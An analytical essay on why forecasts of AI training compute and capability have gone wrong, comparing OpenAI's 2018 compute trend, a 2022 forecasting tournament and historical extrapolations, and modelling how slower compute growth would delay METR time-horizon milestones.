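OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. It rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition model, in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It warned that past growth could not show how long the trend would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident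 that it would end soon.

The trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly twice OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. At the trend's rate of 11.5x a year, the record would have grown about 550-fold in the 31 months between the two systems.

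The size of the miss depends on where the trend line starts. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) used a lower line, which put the largest training run at the time of GPT-3's release at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 was only 5.5 times smaller than that, and AlphaGo Zero had been far above the line. But the line rose too fast, and by September 2026 even this lower version had reached about 10^31 FLOP, some 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

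Growth picked up again, but at a lower rate. Epoch AI measures growth of 5x a year in the training compute of leading language models, starting in 2020. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra, the record for training compute grew only 2.7x a year, because AlphaGo Zero was so large for its time.

The error likely arose because part of the growth came from a one-time move to large clusters, which OpenAI's own account describes. Before 2014, most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs. Over the next two years, large experiments used 10 to 100, and then new methods let developers use many more at once. A one-time gain like this can hide slower underlying growth. Once researchers had made the move, further growth needed much larger budgets, and before GPT-3 few companies had a commercial reason to provide them.

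### A correct warning about the wrong thing

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) was already asking, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, how long anyone could afford such growth. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the most detailed case that it would not last. They expected the 3.4-month doubling trend to break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already, because of cost, a limited supply of chips, and the difficulty of moving data between thousands of processors.

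The cost estimates come from extending the trend line for computing power and multiplying by a price. At Google's cloud prices, 10^20 FLOP cost roughly $500, so GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than US annual GDP. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later.

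Lohn and Musser reached a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. They estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI processors a year. By December 2025, one model on the trend line would have needed every processor in every cloud data center for three years. A tenfold error in their supply estimate would have moved that date by only a year.

They were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last. They also made a good guess about the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Their estimate of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP or more was less than twice Epoch AI's later estimate of 2.1 × 10^25. This was partly luck, because they had assumed 17.5 trillion parameters, far more than outside estimates of GPT-4's size, and the model was probably trained on far more text than their formula required.

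Their prediction of what would follow was less accurate. They expected future progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on more compute, but training compute kept growing about 5x a year. They also reported that some experts doubted whether developers could split language model training among many more processors than they already did. The largest model they described used 4,480 GPUs, while GPT-4 used about 24,000 and GPT-6 Astra more than 100,000.

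Lohn and Musser had shown that growth of 11.5x a year was impossible, but their argument did not rule out any lower rate. If compute grows 5x a year and its price stays constant, a cost that starts at $5 million takes about five years to pass $13 billion. It takes longer if chips get cheaper. Forecasting whether compute would grow 5x or 1.5x a year required a separate argument about budgets.

### What the 2022 tournament expected

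The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. They worked in teams, and the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning. One question asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

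Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives median forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2024 of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The superforecasters' high-end forecast was $70 million. Their median was probably already too low when they submitted it. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022, though this was not public at the time. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost nearly $500 million, and OpenAI probably spent most of that in 2024. Metaculus' question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* resolved at $178 million for the first year it covered.

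The forecasters' growth rates were further off than their starting point. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2030 implied that spending would rise 6 to 11 percent a year, and the experts' answers implied 6 to 20 percent. At 11 percent a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $35 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2030, but Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the teams' reasons. Teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Some thought that recent spending had been for status. One team cited an article from AI Impacts, which had also published Carey's, to argue that growth was unsustainable. Many forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest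 multiplier.

The observation about stable costs was reasonable, since the record had barely moved between 2018 and 2021. The tournament's forecasters extrapolated from this lull, which followed the surge that OpenAI had extrapolated from. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed and gave companies a commercial reason to spend more. Discussion did not correct the error, as the experts began with much higher forecasts for 2030 and lowered them after exchanging arguments with the superforecasters.

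In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, partly because that figure was consistent with OpenAI's 2018 trend. She thought an $80 million run was quite likely by the end of 2021, which was too early, and in 2022 she became more doubtful about the $1 billion forecast. Yet $1 billion was only about twice the cost of Grok 4. Cotra had asked how much companies could afford and would have reason to spend, while most of the tournament's forecasters asked how much companies were already spending.

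The tournament's forecasts of chip prices were also too pessimistic. Its median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of the current figure was already outside the forecasters' 90 percent range. Part of the gap arose because the question was about retail prices, and large companies pay less. Some forecasters also used old data and predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the price at the time.

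In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers of a forecasting tournament scored 38 questions whose answers were known, leaving out those on compute. Participants had underestimated progress on AI tests. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the same people were too optimistic about green technology. The experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. These results come from about 30 superforecasters and fewer than two dozen experts, only five to seven of whom specialized in AI, so they are not enough to judge forecasting tournaments in general.

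Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was considerably more accurate but still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The organizers note that the simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

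### The internet's electricity and its traffic

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet would need far more power plants. Mills estimated that it already used about 8 percent of US electricity, and they thought it reasonable to project that computers and the internet would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Mills's estimate of current use item by item and concluded that it was about eight times too high. Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. The Berkeley group later calculated that all the country's office and network equipment used about 2 percent of its electricity.

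The projection failed because data centers became more efficient almost as fast as their computing work grew. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centers did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6 percent more electricity. Computing per unit of electricity therefore grew about 1.25x a year. Chips improved, operators ran several jobs on each server instead of leaving it mostly idle, and work moved from small server rooms to large sites that waste less power on cooling.

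Some of those gains could be made only once, because server utilization can't exceed 100 percent and cooling power can't fall below zero. As these savings ran out and AI chips arrived, electricity use began to climb, and US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024. That was still under 5 percent of the country's electricity, 25 years after Huber and Mills wrote. A forecast that extended the flat trend of 2010 to 2018 would also have been wrong, but too low.

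In 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated a damaging claim, common in the telecommunications industry, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. OpenAI later found almost exactly the same doubling time for training compute. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T collected what data they could find and concluded that traffic was doubling roughly every year. It had doubled about every 100 days in 1995 and 1996, when the public first came online, and people in the industry kept quoting that rate after growth had slowed.

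Over four years, doubling every 100 days multiplies internet traffic by about 25,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16. Telecommunications companies laid fiber for growth closer to the faster rate, and most of it sat unused when the industry crashed in 2001 and 2002. No physical limit had stopped the trend. Anyone who checked recent traffic would have seen the mistake at once, but the network operators that had the data seldom published it.

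### Solar power and the underestimation of growth

The International Energy Agency's projections for solar power are the best-known errors in the other direction. The main scenario in its 2009 *World Energy Outlook* had global solar capacity growing about 1.12x a year, from 23 GW to 244 GW by 2030. Capacity instead grew about 1.4x a year and passed 244 GW in 2016. By the end of 2023, it was about 1,400 GW. Later editions started from the higher level, but for years they still projected roughly flat yearly additions.

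The agency points out that these are scenarios based on policies governments have adopted or announced, not predictions. This is a fair defense of any single edition but a weaker one of the series, because governments kept adding policies and the scenarios kept leaving out the additions still to come. The projections also gave too little weight to the effect of sales on price. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total production, so every year of strong sales made the next year's panels cheaper and brought in new buyers.

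Psychologists have found that people also underestimate exponential growth when no policy or market is involved. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) gave people a short series of numbers, such as a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to estimate the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In such tasks it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value.

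People underestimated exponential growth more when the growth rate was higher. Neither graphs, nor an explanation of exponential growth, nor everyday experience with growing quantities removed the error. Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that showing people more data points did not help either. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's mathematical description, people use too small an exponent and then partly compensate by scaling up the result. If a quantity grows 5x a year, someone who halved the exponent would expect it to grow 25-fold over four years instead of 625-fold.

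This bias does not explain every forecast that was too low. The participants in these experiments estimated by intuition, whereas the energy agency used computer models, and anyone who draws a straight line on a logarithmic chart avoids the bias. It may have influenced the tournament's forecasters who applied a "modest multiplier" to current costs. Others had seen the growth rates and argued that they could not continue, which is a judgment about the world rather than a miscalculation. The bias also can't explain why OpenAI's trend and the claim about internet traffic were much too high.

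### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. The forecast was roughly right. In 1975 Moore predicted slower growth, with a doubling every two years, and that rate has held for decades. Engineers predicted its end many times, often because the wavelength of the light used to print circuits seemed too long for the next generation of chips. Each time, chip makers moved to shorter wavelengths or improved the optics.

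Parts of the trend did end, however. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin separates several measures that people often treat as one. The number of transistors on the best chips was still growing exponentially when she wrote, shortly after GPT-4's release. But clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, had been flat since 2004. By one consultancy's figures, the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose. Moore's original observation was about the cheapest way to make a component, so the law in its first form may have ended more than a decade before most people noticed.

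When designers could no longer make processors run faster, they kept computing power growing by putting more processors on each chip and dividing the work among them. Lohn and Musser suggest that the resulting focus on parallel computing is largely what made the growth of AI compute possible. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2004 that clock speeds would stop rising would have been wrong to conclude that computing power would stop rising too.

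In her own forecasts, Constantin cited an expectation that printing chips with light will reach its limits around 2029, and an estimate that transistors will be so small by about 2030 that random heat could switch them on and off. It is too early to judge either. She also described a scenario in which memory limits growth. The speed at which chips can read from memory had risen 30-fold in 20 years, while their arithmetic speed had risen 90,000-fold. If memory speed kept rising at that rate and developers refused to let the time spent waiting for memory more than double, compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. She compared this to waiting until 2040 for GPT-5.

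Compute passed the 2040 limit in under two years. Grok-3, released in February 2025, used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. The calculation had treated memory speed as if a whole training run shared one connection, but each added chip brings its own memory, so total memory speed grows with the cluster. Chip makers also switched to faster, more expensive memory. Constantin had named high-bandwidth memory as a possible solution, but thought its price and heat would make it hard to scale. It was expensive, as she expected, but AI companies bought it anyway. Her less restrictive scenario was closer to what happened. In that scenario, compute could keep growing at its recent pace if developers used many more chips and spent far more money.

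### What separated the trends that held from those that broke

The next table compares the growth rates that four of these forecasts implied with what happened.

| Forecast | Quantity | Growth expected per year | Growth observed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce, 1998 | Internet traffic | 12.6x | About 2x |
| OpenAI's trend, 2018 | Largest training run | 11.5x | 2.7x, from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra |
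| International Energy Agency, 2009 | Solar capacity | 1.12x | About 1.4x, to 2016 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Cost of the largest training run | 1.06x to 1.11x | 2.2x, from GPT-4 to Grok 4 |

The two forecasts that were too high extrapolated very fast growth from a very low starting point. The two that were too low assumed that growth would nearly stop but did not identify a limit that would cause this.

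Computing power kept growing when some of its inputs did not, largely because designers found substitutes. When clock speeds stalled, they used parallel processors, and when memory was slow, they bought better memory. But substitution can also make a forecast of an input wrong. Huber and Mills correctly predicted that people would do vastly more computing, but they overestimated the electricity it would use because computers became more efficient. A forecast of AI's power demand could be wrong for the same reason, while a forecast of training compute is not exposed to this error in the same way.

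**Room before a limit** is easiest to judge in years of growth. In 2018, OpenAI considered absolute limits far away because the world's hardware budget was about 200,000 times the cost of the largest cluster. At constant prices, growth of 11.5x a year would cover that factor in five years. The multiple was much smaller for solar power in 2009, when the world's power plants had a total capacity of about 5,000 GW, roughly 220 times that of solar. But at 1.4x a year, that left room for 16 years of growth. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year. If it tripled every year, it would match the size of the US economy in about three years.

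**Buyers** matter because a trend can stop long before it reaches a limit if nobody will pay to continue it. AI developers could have paid for much larger training runs in 2019, but did not until they expected a return. Solar power had buyers first because governments subsidized it and later because it was cheap. The fiber companies built for customers who did not exist yet. Willingness to pay is probably the hardest of these conditions to forecast, since one product, ChatGPT, changed it within months.

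These conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. In 1998 internet traffic seemed to meet all of them. Engineers were finding ways to send more data through each fiber, the network was still small, and investors were eager. The forecast still failed because it used an outdated growth rate. Forecasters need to check that a trend is continuing before they ask what might stop it. This is hard to do for AI compute because developers no longer publish the figures.

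### Remembered forecasts are a selected sample

People remember the solar projections because the error was so large and persistent, and Moore's prediction because it held. They seldom retell forecasts that were off by 20 percent, so a collection of famous cases exaggerates how often extrapolations fail badly. It also can't reliably show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common.

Writers also choose examples that fit their argument. Those who expect AI to keep growing cite solar power, and those who expect a slowdown could just as fairly cite nuclear power. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had about 100. Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies avoids much of this selection problem because they applied one rule to every series, although they too left out technologies whose costs had not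 fallen. The tournament's organizers avoided it by fixing the questions before anyone knew the answers, and the results include large errors in both directions.

The record for AI itself is limited, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. OpenAI's trend, Lohn and Musser's warning and the tournament's spending question all concern the same series over less than a decade. The same lull and recovery decided how each turned out, so together they are little more than one independent case. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, the year covered by the ceilings Epoch AI calculated in 2024.

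## What slower compute growth would do to forecasts of AI capability

If compute grows more slowly than a capability forecast assumes, the forecast dates move later, by an amount that depends on how closely capability follows compute. Whitfill and colleagues derived a simple rule for this delay, and AI progress in 2026 has partly tested the rule.

### What the time horizon measures

The rule measures ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

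chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b ln T − a))

Here T is the time a person needs for the task, and a and b are fitted separately for each model. The chance of success is 50 percent when b ln T equals a, so the time horizon is e^(a/b). METR also reports the horizon at 80 percent reliability, which is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 10 hours.

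AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them much faster.

METR's data give a more reliable estimate of the time horizon's growth rate than of its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

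The gap may be much larger on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every seven months, a 33-fold increase takes about three years. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. A date forecast for METR's tasks could therefore be several years too early for ordinary research work.

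### From compute growth to longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues start from two observations about 2019 to 2025. Time horizons doubled about every seven months, and the compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. Their model links the two through algorithmic efficiency, A, which multiplies the effect of training compute, C. The time horizon Y depends only on the product:

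Y = F(A × C)

Developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E. The model borrows an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run

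growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute, C and E grow at the same rate. The growth of the time horizon is then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. Because horizons and compute both grew steadily, γ must have been roughly constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

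In this model, compute therefore contributes to capability in two ways, through the training run and through the experiments that make training more efficient. A forecaster who slows the growth of training compute but leaves algorithmic progress unchanged would predict a much shorter delay.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in size and training compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

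The test used 30 data points, each pairing a model with a benchmark. A single slope explained most of the variation within the groups, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). Llama models of every size trained on the same text, so some had a less efficient balance of size and data than others. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to predict text equally well, which raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

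This is modest support for the rule. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. The test also provides no evidence on whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, the more disputed half of the model.

The points level off slightly at the top, which could mean returns to compute are falling. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, the R² rose to 0.972 and the forecast delays became much longer.

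### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimate of future compute on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own spending, in which growth slows around 2028. Under that projection, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. A model that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

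As with higher compute thresholds, the delay is longer for the stricter standard:

delay = doublings still needed at the slowdown × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

Suppose the doubling time for time horizons rises from 7 to 14 months when a model's 50 percent horizon is 40 hours and its 80 percent horizon is 10 hours. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, would take about two more doublings for the 50 percent horizon and four for the 80 percent horizon. Each doubling would take 7 months longer, so the slowdown would delay the first by about 14 months and the second by about 28.

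In the OpenAI data, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. The next table assumes that this continues and applies the rule to several growth rates from earlier forecasts.

| Growth of research compute | Time horizon doubles every | From one-week to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3x a year (past trend) | 7 months | 1.2 years |
| 2.5x a year | 9 months | 1.6 years |
| 1.7x a year | 16 months | 2.7 years |
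| 1.4x a year | 25 months | 4.2 years |

If returns to compute are falling, these times are too short. In the version that accounts for falling returns, OpenAI's projected slowdown delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

### Whether the past relation still holds

The rule depends on a steady relation between compute and ability, but ability has grown faster since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster that October. If compute alone had caused the faster growth in horizons, growth in research compute would have had to increase from 3.3x a year to about 5.3x. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew only 1.8x in 2025, or about 2.4x after allowing for cheaper computing.

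The likely cause is the shift to reasoning models. A new training method can raise ability for a few years without faster compute growth, and the model doesn't predict when the next one will come. The rule therefore works better for estimating average growth over many years than for predicting any particular year.

The main model also leaves out research staff. Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix, using an estimate that labor contributes about two thirds of the input to algorithmic research and that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year. With staff included, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so adding them changes the result only slightly.

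By the same formula, if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, research labor would have to grow 6.7x a year to make up the whole loss. No company could hire people that fast, but it might be able to increase its research labor that fast by running more AI researchers, or better ones.

### Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their own algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming, in their main model, that compute is the only input to research, so extra AI researchers have no effect. They say their forecast fails if such an explosion is possible.

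The next table shows how much depends on that assumption if growth in training compute falls from 4x a year to 1.4x. It uses the paper's estimate that algorithms become 3.5x more efficient each year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9x to 37x. At that rate, effective compute (A × C) grows 14x a year when training compute grows 4x.

| Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | Efficiency | Effective compute | Growth of time horizon compared with before |
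|---|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.36x a year | 1.9x a year | 24% |
| Continues unchanged | 3.5x a year | 4.9x a year | 60% |
| Doubles its pace because of AI researchers | 12x a year | 17x a year | 108% |

The case for a compute limit is that researchers have to run experiments to learn what works, and experiments need chips. Economists describe inputs that need each other with this formula, where K is compute, L is research labor and S is the speed of progress:

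S = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If K stays at 1 and labor grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and S can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Epoch AI applied an estimate from US manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times today's speed, however many AI researchers a company ran.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this limit is too low. Factory data typically cover about a twofold range in labor per unit of capital, while AI could increase research labor by many orders of magnitude. The data also show what happens when a factory adds workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster.

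A more specific reply is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Over the past decade, the world's compute has grown more slowly than the largest training runs, so developers could run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is evidence against the objection that only experiments near that size matter.

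Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which implies a maximum speed of at least 32 times today's. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. Forethought bases its range for ρ mostly on judgments about what unlimited researchers could achieve, so the range is no better measured than the manufacturing figure. Its argument that factory data are a poor guide is more convincing than its own estimate.

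Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs, so slower compute growth would reduce their benefit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that would have needed 10^26 FLOP with last year's algorithms, so the new algorithms appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. At last year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, they might reduce it by a factor of only 2.5. Davidson thinks this overestimate is small in practice because companies probably measure progress every few months, during which compute grows little, but companies have not published the data to check this.

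Direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is hard to interpret. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

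The forum writer nostalgebraist offers one such interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused the first change, it could also have caused the second. A one-time gain from a new method would not protect progress from a compute slowdown the way a lasting doubling of research speed would.

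AI models are also still weak at some parts of AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Companies may therefore be able to automate coding long before they can automate choosing which experiments to run.

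### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining record also shows how training improves. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of e^−0.99, or 37 percent.

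overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a typical probability of 40 percent. A model at 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50 percent.

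Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. METR has since given a range of four to ten times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

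The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, about as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period before the break. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later.

### Stored-up progress or faster research

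gw, who attributes the surge to two years of stored-up research, argues that METR should have treated this backlog as the default explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Computing capacity had accumulated too, so the company could follow that model with several larger runs in quick succession.

Independent figures fit this account. OpenAI's compute stock grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, yet GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If a backlog explains the surge, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the recent rate. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in late 2026, that average is about 0.04 a year, roughly a quarter of the recent rate.

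AI help with research could also have accelerated pretraining. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, is a partial check, because a backlog at OpenAI should leave it unchanged, whereas AI assistance should speed up both companies. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That pattern suggests a backlog at OpenAI on top of a smaller acceleration at both. The companies used different test data, so the slopes are not directly comparable.

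Some of the bend could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some progress before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's whole shape is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small set of text for testing. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result.

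### Why other measures show no break

If pretraining loss determined ability, capability measures should also have started rising faster in early 2026. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index, MCI, shows this acceleration. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers proposed that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. Models can write as much as they need on both indexes, so a model can score higher by reasoning better even if its pretraining loss has barely changed.

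METR hypothesizes that OpenAI's gains before 2026 came mainly from better use of output, and that its later gains came more from pretraining. If so, the total could rise smoothly while the source of the gains changed. The hypothesis appears in a note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

Other evidence supports the premise that models can become more capable without a lower loss. Kaplan found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

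This is another reason for forecasters to use total research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues do, instead of the largest training run. A forecast based on GPT-5's smaller training run, or on OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss between 2023 and 2025, would have predicted a slowdown in capabilities that did not happen.

OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so the loss data can't show how much a given increase in compute improves ability. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger training runs caused the fall in loss, and a compute slowdown would slow that fall again. If they lie well below the curve, OpenAI has learned to reach a lower loss with the same amount of compute, and the slowdown would matter less for as long as such improvements continue.
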